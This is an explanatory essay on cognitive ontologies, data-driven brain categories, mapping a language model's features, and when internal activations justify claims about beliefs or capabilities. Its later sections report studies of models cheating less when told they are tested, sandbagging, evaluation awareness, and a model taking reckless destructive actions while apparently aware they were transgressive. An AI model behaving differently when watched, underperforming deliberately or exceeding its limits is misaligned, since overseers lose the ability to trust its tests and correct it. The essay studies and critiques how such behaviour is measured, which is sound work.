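A cognitive ontology is a list of the mental processes that researchers assume to exist and the relations between them. Psychologists have not agreed on one. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four published definitions of working memory. One describes keeping a limited amount of information active, while another describes a system that provides access to whatever information current thinking requires. The psychologist Walter Mischel complained that his colleagues won't use one another's theories.

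Researchers also name tasks after the processes they hope to measure. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with "working memory task" in the title or abstract. In 99 abstracts, the phrase was "N-back working memory task". In an N-back task, people say whether each item matches the one shown N items earlier. Other researchers seriously doubt that this measures working memory.

Poldrack and colleagues set up the Cognitive Atlas to make such assumptions explicit. It is an online knowledge base that experts write and edit, with separate entries for mental concepts, which nobody can observe directly, and tasks, which are procedures. The atlas can record that one concept is a kind or part of another. It can therefore represent Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, in which a store for the sounds of words is one part of a larger system.

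A third relation, "measured by", connects a concept to a comparison between two conditions of a task. In the Sternberg task, people see a short list of items, wait, and then say whether a test item was on it. Comparing lists of similar-sounding words with lists of different-sounding ones might measure the memory store for sounds. Comparing test items that were on the list with items that weren't might instead measure an aspect of decision-making. A label such as "working memory task" doesn't distinguish between these comparisons.

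The atlas was modeled on the Gene Ontology, in which biologists have defined more than 26,000 biological processes. But geneticists are unlikely to change their minds about which chemical bases make up DNA, whereas psychological concepts go in and out of fashion, often without anyone having refuted them. Poldrack and Yarkoni doubt that there is a single correct list of these concepts. They expect a formal list to help mainly by showing when two researchers use the same word for different things.

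The atlas's "measured by" links supply part of the second step in Poldrack's account of reverse inference, the assumption that earlier tasks engaged a particular process. Recording these claims in the atlas makes them easy to find and dispute, but doesn't test them. The atlas will also contain any mistakes the experts made in dividing cognition into categories.

### Building categories from 18,155 articles

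An alternative is to let brain activity help determine the categories. Some researchers had looked for brain regions that tend to be active together, then asked which tasks activate them. Others had looked for terms that appear in the same articles, then mapped each group of terms onto the brain. *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), by Beam, Potts and colleagues including Poldrack, used both kinds of information to define categories.

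They first set aside 20% of their articles for adjusting the method and 10% for a final test, and built the categories from the other 70%:

1. **Collect the activations.** The 18,155 articles, most of them from Neurosynth and BrainMap, reported 605,292 coordinates. The team assigned these to 118 anatomical structures and recorded, for each article, which structures it reported at least once.
2. **Choose a vocabulary.** They compiled 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks, such as "retrieval", "emotional memory" and "face identification task", and searched the full text of each article for them.
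3. **Weight the links.** For each term and structure, they compared how often the two occurred in the same article with how often this would happen by chance.
4. **Group the structures.** A clustering program put structures with similar links to the 1,683 terms into the same circuit. The team repeated this for every number of circuits from 2 to 50.
5. **Describe the circuits.** They gave each circuit the 25 terms that correlated most strongly with activity in its structures.
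6. **Shorten the lists.** They kept between 5 and 25 terms per circuit, choosing the number that gave the best predictions in both directions, from terms to structures (forward inference) and from structures to terms (reverse inference). The term with the most connections to others on the list became the name of the category, or "domain".

The weight in the third step is the pointwise mutual information:

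PMI = log [ P(term and structure) / ( P(term) × P(structure) ) ]

Suppose a term appears in 200 of 10,000 articles and a structure in 1,000. By chance, they would occur together in 20 articles. If they occur together in 60, the ratio of observed to expected articles is 3, and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. This ratio also equals the probability of activity given the term (60/200) divided by the overall probability of activity (1,000/10,000), which is how Poldrack measured selectivity in 2006. So the program groups structures that are selective for the same terms.

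A rare term can have a high ratio. None of the 25 terms with the highest PMI for the left amygdala appeared in more than 0.2% of the articles, so the team switched to correlations in the fifth step. This gave its circuit more familiar terms, including "fear", "emotion" and "memory".

Beam and colleagues focused on the version with six domains, named memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Some of the combinations are surprising. The memory domain includes emotional terms, the cognition domain mixes mental control with emotion and salience, and the manipulation domain combines processing a stimulus with responding to it, which psychologists usually separate. The version with eight domains separates memory from emotion, and the version with 22 has separate domains for encoding and recall. Beam and colleagues don't regard any of these numbers as the right one.

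### Did the new categories do better?

The team compared the six domains with two frameworks written by experts. The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), from the US National Institute of Mental Health, divide mental function into six domains, including negative valence (fear and related states) and social processes. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), which psychiatrists use for diagnosis, supplied nine groups of disorders. A program found terms in the imaging literature close in meaning to the language of each framework.

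Classifiers then used the brain structures reported in each article of the final test set to predict whether the article made above-average use of a domain's terms. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random article with above-average use higher than a random article without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows 99.9% confidence intervals for the derived domains' lead in average AUC.

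| Prediction | Lead over RDoC | Lead over the DSM |
|---|---|---|
| From brain structures to terms | 0.019 to 0.073 | 0.032 to 0.111 |
| From terms to brain structures | 0.020 to 0.049 | 0.055 to 0.091 |

The derived domains performed better in both directions, by a few percentage points over RDoC and somewhat more over the DSM. When the team replaced the simpler classifiers with neural networks, the lead in reverse inference was less certain and was not significant over either framework at the same strict level. The derived domains also divided the literature into more distinct groups of articles than RDoC did, and resembled individual articles more closely than the DSM's categories did.

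The test articles were new, so the lead can't come from memorising the old ones. But the comparison favoured the derived domains. Beam and colleagues had picked the terms for those domains because they went with particular brain structures, but had picked the terms for RDoC and the DSM by meaning. It would be fairer to compare the derived domains with a version of RDoC in which the program had also selected, from terms of suitable meaning, the ones that brain activity predicts best. The DSM was at a further disadvantage because it was designed to classify disorders, not to describe how the brain normally works.

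Like Neurosynth's maps, these predictions are about the words in an article, not what its volunteers were doing. The method combines all the experiments in an article. Beam and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers tend to look for functions that psychologists have already described.

The vocabulary also came from existing psychology, including RDoC, BrainMap's categories and the Cognitive Atlas, so the program could regroup existing terms but couldn't identify a process that had no name. In the invented database, it might put "language" and "music" in one domain, but a person would still have to suggest that the domain concerns structured sequences. The brain data did affect the grouping, though. When the team clustered the terms without coordinates, the result was more like both expert frameworks, with a separate domain for emotion and none for reward.

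Some of the surprising combinations may reflect the limits of brain scanners more than the organization of the mind. In the six-domain version, pleasant and unpleasant emotion share a circuit that includes the amygdala, but recordings in rodents show separate populations of amygdala nerve cells for the two. The method also assigns each of the 118 structures to exactly one circuit, so it could not split a structure that contained both language tissue and tissue for demanding tasks of any kind, as Broca's area does. It also has to put the insula and the anterior cingulate in one circuit each, although they are active in a wide range of tasks.

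### What sort of function does a region have?

Beam and colleagues looked for categories that fit the brain more closely. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether brain regions have the kind of function that would make such categories possible.

Cathy Price and Karl Friston started the current debate in 2005. They pointed out that tasks as different as naming pictures, reading braille and judging whether words rhyme can activate the same region, and proposed describing its function more abstractly. For part of the left fusiform gyrus, they suggested "sensorimotor integration". Described this way, the invented region's function would be to follow structured sequences. Its activity would be strong evidence of that process but wouldn't show whether the person was hearing a sentence or a melody.

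The philosopher Colin Klein objected in 2012 that functions abstract enough to cover everything a region does are unlikely to interest psychologists much. "Sensorimotor integration" could describe a large part of what any brain does. Genon and colleagues' "sequential processing" has the same weakness. Klein proposed that a region's function depends on its context, including what the rest of the brain is doing. The invented region might process grammar when it works with language areas and harmony when it works with auditory ones. A researcher who knew the context could draw a more specific conclusion from the region's activity, but would also need to know the false-positive rate in that context, which may be hard to estimate because there may be many contexts and few studies of each.

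Michael Anderson, in *After Phrenology* (2014), argued that evolution and learning put the same brain region to many uses, and that researchers should describe a region by its profile of uses instead of looking for a single function. The invented region's profile would be 60% for language, 60% for music and 5% for everything else. These probabilities are inputs to Bayes' theorem, so a profile is convenient for reverse inference. But someone has to choose its categories. If the database had only one category for all sound, the profile would look different even though the brain was the same. Anderson hoped that statistical analysis of many profiles would reveal a smaller set of underlying factors, which might not match any familiar psychological concept.

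Carrie Figdor, Daniel Burnston and other philosophers raise a problem for all three proposals. They argue that researchers can't separate a list of processes from a list of tasks. Activation data come from tasks that researchers design with a theory in mind. For example, a psychologist who thinks that recognising faces is just one case of recognising objects will choose different control tasks from someone who thinks it is a separate ability, and may then find a different set of processes.

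The choice of tasks can change the categories even when every measurement is correct. Suppose regions P and Q are both active in every reading task, but only P is active in music tasks. In a database with 98 reading tasks and two music tasks, their activity matches in 98% of tasks, and a clustering program will probably treat them as one unit. With 50 of each, their activity matches in only half the tasks, and the program will probably separate them. Beam and colleagues' weighting corrects for how often a term appears but not for how many terms a topic has, so a topic with 40 terms on the list has more influence on the grouping than a topic with two.

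A category can be useful without having its own brain region. Petersen and Fiez observed in 1993 that nobody should expect to find a brain area for the tennis forehand, because a forehand combines many simpler operations. Poldrack and Yarkoni say the same of working memory. They think the case for giving up the concept, if nothing in the brain matches it, depends on whether a replacement turns out to be more useful. Other sciences often use several classifications at once. Biologists, for example, group animals by ancestry for some purposes and by diet for others, and both groupings are valid. If cognition is similar, two researchers who divide it differently may both be right, but they will calculate different selectivities for the same region.

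### A map of a language model

Studying a language model avoids some of these obstacles, because researchers can give it thousands of tasks and record each of its features exactly. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this to build an atlas of a model in the style of brain mapping.

They began with 5,683 papers on language models from recent AI conferences. From these, they extracted a list of 45 capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verification and ethical reasoning, along with the tests that the papers used to measure each one. Then they mapped Google's Gemma 2 2B in four stages:

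1. **Record.** The model read questions from these tests together with their correct answers. The team recorded the activity of its sparse autoencoder features, about 426,000 in all, and averaged it over each sentence of the answers.
2. **Filter.** They kept features that were active in more than 3% of the sentences, and dropped the half that responded most broadly.
3. **Group.** A clustering program put features with similar patterns of response into the same group, with a small penalty for combining features from distant layers. Sun and colleagues call each group a parcel, as neuroscientists do with divisions of the cortex.
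4. **Label.** A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, read the keywords and sentences that went with strong activity in each parcel and wrote a name and a description. Examples are "Country Identification" and "Contradiction Analysis".

The team tried parcel counts from 10 to 300 in steps of 10 and chose 270, which had the highest combined score. Clustering quality made up only 40% of that score. The rest came from a language model's ratings of how good the parcels' descriptions were and how little they overlapped. The choice of 270 therefore partly reflects how finely a language model can describe the parcels in words.

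Sun and colleagues report several kinds of support for the map. In one test, they took the ten sentences that activated each parcel most strongly and measured how similar the sentences were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.638 for sentences from the same parcel and 0.433 for sentences from different parcels. The test statistic, 36,585, is the largest possible with 270 parcels, which means that similarity was higher within the parcel than between parcels in all 270 cases.

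This is good evidence that the parcels aren't random collections, but features that respond to a subject or a format would give the same result. If a parcel detected arithmetic notation, the sentences that activated it most strongly would all look like arithmetic, whether or not the model was calculating.

A better test of the labels used 40 sets of questions that had not been used to write them. GPT-OSS-20B predicted from the descriptions which parcels each text would activate. Its rankings matched the recorded activity better than rankings based on random groups of features, individual neurons or keywords alone. The descriptions therefore contain information about when a parcel is active, although they may be wrong about what it does.

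The team also mapped the larger Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and looked for counterparts of each parcel. They paired parcels with similar descriptions and found that activity was more closely related in these pairs than in random pairs. This result is informative because parcels with similar descriptions could have had unrelated activity. The team also found that paired parcels had similar functions more often than random pairs, but this is much less informative because they had used the descriptions to choose the pairs.

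Finally, the team added the directions of a parcel's features to the model's activity, which tended to move its output towards the parcel's description. When they added them at several strengths, they counted the best result for each question and left out answers that hadn't changed. If each change were equally likely to move an answer towards the description or away from it, the best of four independent attempts would move towards it 94% of the time. Scoring random groups of features in the same way would show how much of the effect is specific to the parcel.

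### How much of the map comes from the data?

Sun and colleagues derived the 270 parcels from the model's activity, but they took the 45 capabilities from the literature and named them all before grouping any features. The list contains processes such as causal reasoning, but also goals such as safety, and "zero-shot learning", which means doing a task without having seen examples of it. It reflects what AI researchers were testing between 2023 and 2025, so it couldn't include a process that nobody had a test for.

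To link the parcels to the capabilities, the team calculated a score:

link = ½ × (evidence from activity and interventions) + ½ × (similarity of the two descriptions)

Each part of the score is measured in standard deviations above or below the average for all pairs. The second part compares the wording of a parcel's description with the wording of the capability. Suppose the first parcel is average on the measured evidence but two standard deviations above average on wording, so it scores 1. Another parcel is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the evidence and average on wording, so it scores 0.75. The first parcel gets the stronger link because of what a language model wrote about it. If "Logical Reasoning Core" is a bad name for a parcel, the name still strengthens the parcel's link to the capability of logical reasoning.

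Sun and colleagues then tested whether the links were selective. Parcels with a strong link to a capability were more active on its tests than unrelated parcels, and suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answers more. The second finding is partly circular, because the links were based partly on the effect of suppressing each parcel on those same tests.

The first finding rests on paired t-tests, with values of t between 2.75 and 4.02 for 46 pairs. Dividing by the square root of 46 gives average differences of 0.41 to 0.59 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the linked parcel was the more active one in roughly 66% to 72% of pairs. This is a clear tendency, but it isn't the selectivity that reverse inference needs. Here are two invented parcels with the same difference in average activity:

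| | Parcel A | Parcel B |
|---|---|---|
| With the process | Always fires, average strength 11 | Fires 10% of the time at strength 10 |
| Without the process | Always fires, average strength 10 | Never fires |
| Difference in average activity | 1 | 1 |
| Bayes factor for firing | 1 | Unlimited |

If parcel A fires, we learn nothing, and if parcel B fires, we can be certain of the process. The difference in averages is 1 in both cases, so nobody can calculate a posterior from it. To do that, Sun and colleagues would have to report how often each parcel exceeds some threshold with and without the process. (They do use a "selectivity index" to filter features, but it measures only how concentrated a feature's activity is. A feature that fires at a constant strength on 5% of sentences scores 0.95, whatever those sentences have in common.)

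The missing figures matter when the team uses the map to explain the model's mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, parcels such as "Binary Fact-Check" were more active in true answers, while "Country Identification" was more active in false ones. Sun and colleagues conclude, by reverse inference from the labels, that the false answers came from a failure to evaluate retrieved facts. But true answers to such questions often deny something, so a parcel that responds to the language of denial would also be more active in true answers.

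On NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions, "Country Identification" showed the opposite pattern, with more activity in true answers. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model makes mistakes in two different ways. It also means that activity in this parcel is evidence against an answer's truth in one set of questions and evidence for it in the other, much as Klein would expect. A single Bayes factor averaged over both sets would be misleading for each.

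The map was very good at detecting when the model had failed to refuse a harmful request, with an AUC of about 0.99. But the detector used activity from the whole finished answer, and a reader can usually recognise a refusal from its first sentence. Steering with the same parcels raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B refused on one test from 38.3% to 98.6%. This is a large practical effect, but a model that refused everything would score 100%, so the steered model also needs testing on harmless requests. The rate of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, fell by only about two percentage points.

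Sun and colleagues are more careful to define capabilities by the tasks that test them and not equate them with human faculties, because a person and a model might pass the same memory test by different processes. They note that a person has to remember information from earlier in a conversation, while a model may be able to look it up in its input.

### What would make derived categories better than inherited ones?

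Better prediction of brain activity isn't enough to justify a category, because a category built from activations will naturally predict them well. Poldrack and Yarkoni discuss a choice between a psychological theory with one parameter, which explains 92% of the variation in some behaviour, and a theory with eight, which explains 93%. They would choose the simpler theory on statistical grounds, but they think the more complicated one would probably be more useful if each of its parameters corresponded clearly to something in the brain. Other researchers might reasonably disagree, since the choice depends on what they want the theory for.

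Even so, some results would favour new categories whatever the researcher's purpose. New categories should predict activity in kinds of task that were not used to define them. Beam and colleagues held back some articles for testing, but these covered much the same range of tasks as the rest. A harder test would be to hold back every article on, say, music, and see whether the categories still fitted. The comparison should use equal numbers of new and inherited categories, and researchers should be equally free to choose terms for both that activity predicts well. The new categories should also stay much the same when the mix of tasks or the vocabulary changes.

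The most convincing evidence for a derived category would come from outside the activation data. If two tasks belong to the same category, damage that impairs one should tend to impair the other, and practice at one might improve the other. Beam and colleagues suggest a medical version of this test, in which categories based on brain circuits would predict which patients respond to a treatment. They mention that subtypes of depression based on brain connections have improved predictions of who benefits from magnetic brain stimulation.

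In the first of two outside tests by Sun and colleagues, activity in the 270 parcels predicted brain scans of people listening to stories with an average correlation of 0.407, compared with 0.367 for the best other method. The comparison didn't include 270 random groups of features, so the improvement may come from having fewer, less noisy predictors rather than from how the team grouped the features.

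The second test used the two-step task, in which people make a choice that usually leads to one of two situations, then choose again for a reward. Psychologists have a standard model of how people combine planning with habit in this task. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose improvements to it, once from people's choices alone and once with added information about which parcels were active as Gemma simulated those choices. The second version fitted new participants better in both data sets, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. On one, it scored 262.5 (lower is better), compared with 268.7 for the version based on choices alone and 268.8 for the standard model. New categories ought to bring this kind of benefit. But the comparison uses only one final model from each search, and GPT-5.2 may have had better ideas in one search by luck. Repeating both searches many times would show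 whether the difference was due to luck, and giving some of them shuffled parcel labels would show whether the labels helped.

Ablation offers a more direct test. Han and colleagues measured how disabling the neurons for each of 46 tasks affected the others, but they had sorted the tasks beforehand into language, formal, physical and social reasoning. Someone could instead sort the tasks into four groups using only the model's activity, and see which grouping better predicts which other tasks each ablation impairs. If the activity-based groups predicted this better, and the result held for new tasks and another model, that would be a good reason to prefer them to the four familiar categories.

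## When does internal activity justify attributing a capability?

A feature firing once is little evidence of a capability. Even if we knew that a model had reasoned its way through one logic puzzle, we would know little about how often it could do so. A model that solves one puzzle in 20 on average has a 64% chance of solving at least one if it attempts 20. A report that described only the success would make the model look much better than it is.

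An inactive feature also doesn't prove that a capability is missing. Suppose a model deceives people in one task out of ten, and a deception feature fires in 30% of those cases and never otherwise. The feature then has a 0.97²⁰, or 54%, chance of staying inactive through 20 tasks. In a model that can't deceive anyone, it would certainly stay inactive. Observing no activity in 20 tasks would therefore lower a 50% prior probability that the model can deceive people only to 35%.

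A claim about a capability should state its limits. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks researchers to specify which system has the capability, when, for which tasks, and with what inputs and resources. For example, a model that solves puzzles using a search program may not be able to solve them alone.

### Four conditions for calling an internal state a belief

Philosophers often infer beliefs from choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this works for language models, which can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker that separates true statements from false ones and that helps to determine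 the output. They propose four conditions, each of which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Decode the model's verdicts on settled facts and score them |
| Coherence | The readings are consistent with one another and survive rewording | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a statement with its negation |
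| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | Train a decoder on statements about cities and test it on statements about numbers |
| Use | The marker affects the output as a belief would | Switch the marker from true to false and see whether the answers get worse |

Accuracy can be tested only on settled facts, and many other properties coincide with truth on those facts, as the lie-detection probes showed. Coherence can be checked even when nobody knows the answer. For example, a model's probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd should add up to 1. But coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could pass the same test.

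Herrmann and Levinstein had weak evidence that current models lack uniformity, because other researchers had found different truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides better evidence that models have it. Garg compares each probe's score with a floor, the score a classifier can reach from the wording alone. For statements comparing two numbers, the floor was 97% to 99%, so a probe's success on them shows little. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. The probes reached 97% on the same test, so they had picked up something common to both subjects that the wording doesn't reveal.

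To illustrate the use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, the marker was probably guiding the answer. The test is harder when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because an honest adviser and a swindler both benefit from true beliefs but use them to give different advice.

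Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets conditions for representation in general. Like Harding's conditions, they require the system to use the information a state carries, but the resulting behaviour only has to be robust, not successful. Someone who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map. This seems right for representation, but it means that finding a representation doesn't establish that the system can do anything well.

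### Using a map and making one

Wu asks how far an attribution can extend once a researcher has shown that a system has a representation and uses it well. The main example is a map of six places, stored as a table of which places connect directly. To find a route, a program checks all places one step from the start, then all places two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to any place is a shortest one. If the map is accurate and the program runs correctly, we can credit the system with correct answers about untested routes.

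Two systems with this same map and program could respond differently to a list of the connections in a different network. One records a new map, while the other has no procedure for doing so and keeps the old one. Before receiving the list, both would have given the same answers to every question about the original network, so testing them on that network could not have revealed the difference.

Wu makes a similar argument about learning rules. Suppose devices have four features, such as a trigger and a charge, and there are six possible rules for which devices belong to a category. A system might apply any rule that someone states in full, yet be unable to work out a rule from labelled examples, even when it sees six well-chosen ones that are enough to identify the rule. Learning from a description and learning from examples are therefore separate abilities.

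Wu's framework has five rows, paraphrased here:

| What the evidence establishes | What we may attribute | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects what it does | Recognising that thing across the supported variations | Learning new distinctions |
| It applies a rule or structure by a method known to work under stated conditions | Right answers on untested cases under those conditions | Discovering the rule or structure |
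| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning from descriptions | Learning from examples |
| It repeatedly learns from examples that identify the answer | Learning from such examples | Choosing which observations to make |
| It keeps and reuses what it has learned across stated interruptions | Retention under those conditions | Longer or broader retention |

The rows do not rank systems by intelligence. One system may keep a map for years but be unable to make one, while another may make an accurate map but lose it when its memory is cleared.

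Wu's example of a system that can use a map but not make one is invented. It shows that using a map doesn't guarantee being able to make one, but it doesn't show how often real systems have the first ability without the second. If most systems that use maps well can also make them, then skilled use is good evidence, though not proof, of the ability to make them. Wu accepts that background knowledge of this kind can support attributing that ability, as long as someone supplies it.

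### What the Othello model can do

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "C5". Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

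The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while a more powerful, nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry that such a probe may have computed the board itself. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so it couldn't compute the board from just any encoding of the moves.

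Nanda and colleagues largely settled the matter in 2023 by changing the labels. A linear probe could read the board if it classified discs as "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, and not as black and white. Garg's comparison with a floor confirms how much the labels matter. The floor here comes from a classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores every change of colour. Garg calculates how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe achieves:

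share = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. For black and white, the linear probe scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 set by a classifier that ignores the central rule of the game, so the share is −0.06/0.20, or −30%. For "mine" and "theirs", the probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, and Garg puts the share at 92%. The activations therefore encode the changes of colour in a simple form.

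Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its board. They altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves that the model predicted and the legal ones that it missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game could reach. The model can't have memorised what follows an impossible position, so this is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from the encoded board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites several later studies that also support the view that the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

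A board is much simpler than a set of beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are still useful here. The readings are accurate, and the edits are evidence that the model uses the information. The uniformity condition explains why the choice of labels mattered, since a direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on black's turns and white on white's, and a linear probe for black would therefore have to reverse every turn.

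A coherent model treats a position the same way however the players reached it, and whether a model does this depends on its training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a study by Vafa and colleagues of a model trained on championship games. It predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The model trained on random games did not have this problem. Li and colleagues had also trained a model on championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and the board was harder to read from its internal activity, with a probe error of at least 9.4%.

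The evidence supports the claim that the model trained on random games keeps track of the board and uses it to predict legal moves, even in positions unlike any it has seen. This attribution belongs in the second row of Wu's table. The method isn't perfect, though. Cao and colleagues found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

The evidence doesn't show that the model could learn another game from examples, choose informative moves to try, or remember a new rule in its next game. Training produced the board representation from examples, which is evidence about the training process but not about what the finished model can learn. We also can't say that the model plays well, since it learned from random moves.

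Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, took the Othello results as evidence that large language models build world models and, to that extent, understand the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Beckmann and Queloz, treats them as a compelling example of an internal model of a changing world. Wu has no objection if "understanding" refers to the model's demonstrated use of the board. But the Othello model has only 25 million parameters and was trained only on moves. The results show that learning to predict sequences can produce a world model, but researchers have to test separately whether a given chatbot has one.

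### Should behaviour have the last word?

Some people think that behaviour alone should settle claims about capabilities. A capability is an ability to do something, so the obvious way to find out whether a model can translate Finnish is to give it some Finnish to translate. Internal evidence also seems to depend on behaviour, since Li and colleagues' edits were convincing because they changed the moves the model predicted. Wu's argument is consistent with this view, because it implies that we should find out whether a system can make maps by testing its behaviour on an unfamiliar network.

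This view is right about what a capability is, but no test covers every condition, and knowing how a system works helps to predict what it will do in untested ones. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work covers only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a newer model's behaviour in an obvious test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

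Others argue that internal evidence can outweigh behavioural evidence. Their strongest example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its wrong answers would suggest that it lacks dangerous knowledge, even though its activations still encode that knowledge. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes using probes and sparse autoencoder features to detect sandbagging on a test of hazardous knowledge.

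Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code more often when a prompt looked like an evaluation, so they knew how its behaviour should differ between settings. Steering made the model behave during evaluations as it would in deployment, even though the steering vector was built from the model before this training. The intervention was internal, but it corrected the misleading test by changing the model's behaviour. If a probe finds hazardous knowledge and no prompt or intervention gets the model to use it, we know that the information is recoverable, but not that the model can act on it.

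Internal evidence can also cast doubt on a success, for example by showing that a model looked up memorised answers and will probably fail on new questions. But an unfamiliar method is no reason to deny a capability. Wu describes a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the possible sums in clock arithmetic with 113 numbers. The model learned a method based on Fourier analysis, which is not how people add, but the method also worked on sums outside its training data.

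Another objection is that words from psychology don't fit these systems. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that engineers use "representation" for almost any internal encoding, while philosophers usually require more than a correlation. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and always be right. We can't determine which from correlation alone. Similarly, a "deception" feature that also fires on spy novels has a high false-positive rate if it represents deception, but a low one if it represents stories about secrets.

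Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with a state, as the Othello edits did, rather than giving up psychological words. Some sceptics go further and argue that a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth in some areas because that helped them reproduce. A psychological word may still imply more than anyone has tested. "Keeps track of whose disc is on each square" is a narrower claim than "understands Othello", and optimists and sceptics could agree on how to test it.

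### How Anthropic reads awareness from activations

AI laboratories now use internal readings when they assess new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of activations in a section on how reliable its other alignment tests are. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning. This makes internal readings more attractive, because that reasoning may not reveal everything that affects the model's behaviour.

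Some of these readings only help researchers decide what to examine. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a program that monitored features for deception, reward hacking and other concepts during training. It flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile, grouped them, and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A percentile threshold picks out the strongest activations even if the model never deceives anyone, so the number of flags doesn't measure how common deception is, though flagging is still a sensible way to choose which transcripts to read.

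Researchers also use internal activity to draw conclusions about a model's state of mind. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that Anthropic's analyses indicated "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". A model that reads a rule and then breaks it will probably represent the idea of breaking rules. To show awareness in a stronger sense, Anthropic would need evidence that the internal activity differs between when the model breaks a rule itself and when it only reads about a rule being broken.

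Anthropic's most detailed claims concern evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings showed the model treating the situation as a test and linked this to a specific choice it made.

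Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects how much it can trust its safety tests. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

None of these percentages is a sensitivity or a false-positive rate, and without those we can't tell how often the model was aware of a test. The share of flagged transcripts depends on all three quantities:

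flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose the method catches 80% of the transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice:

| Assumed false-positive rate | True share implied by 43% flagged | Chance that a flagged transcript is a real case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 94% |
| 30% | 26% | 48% |

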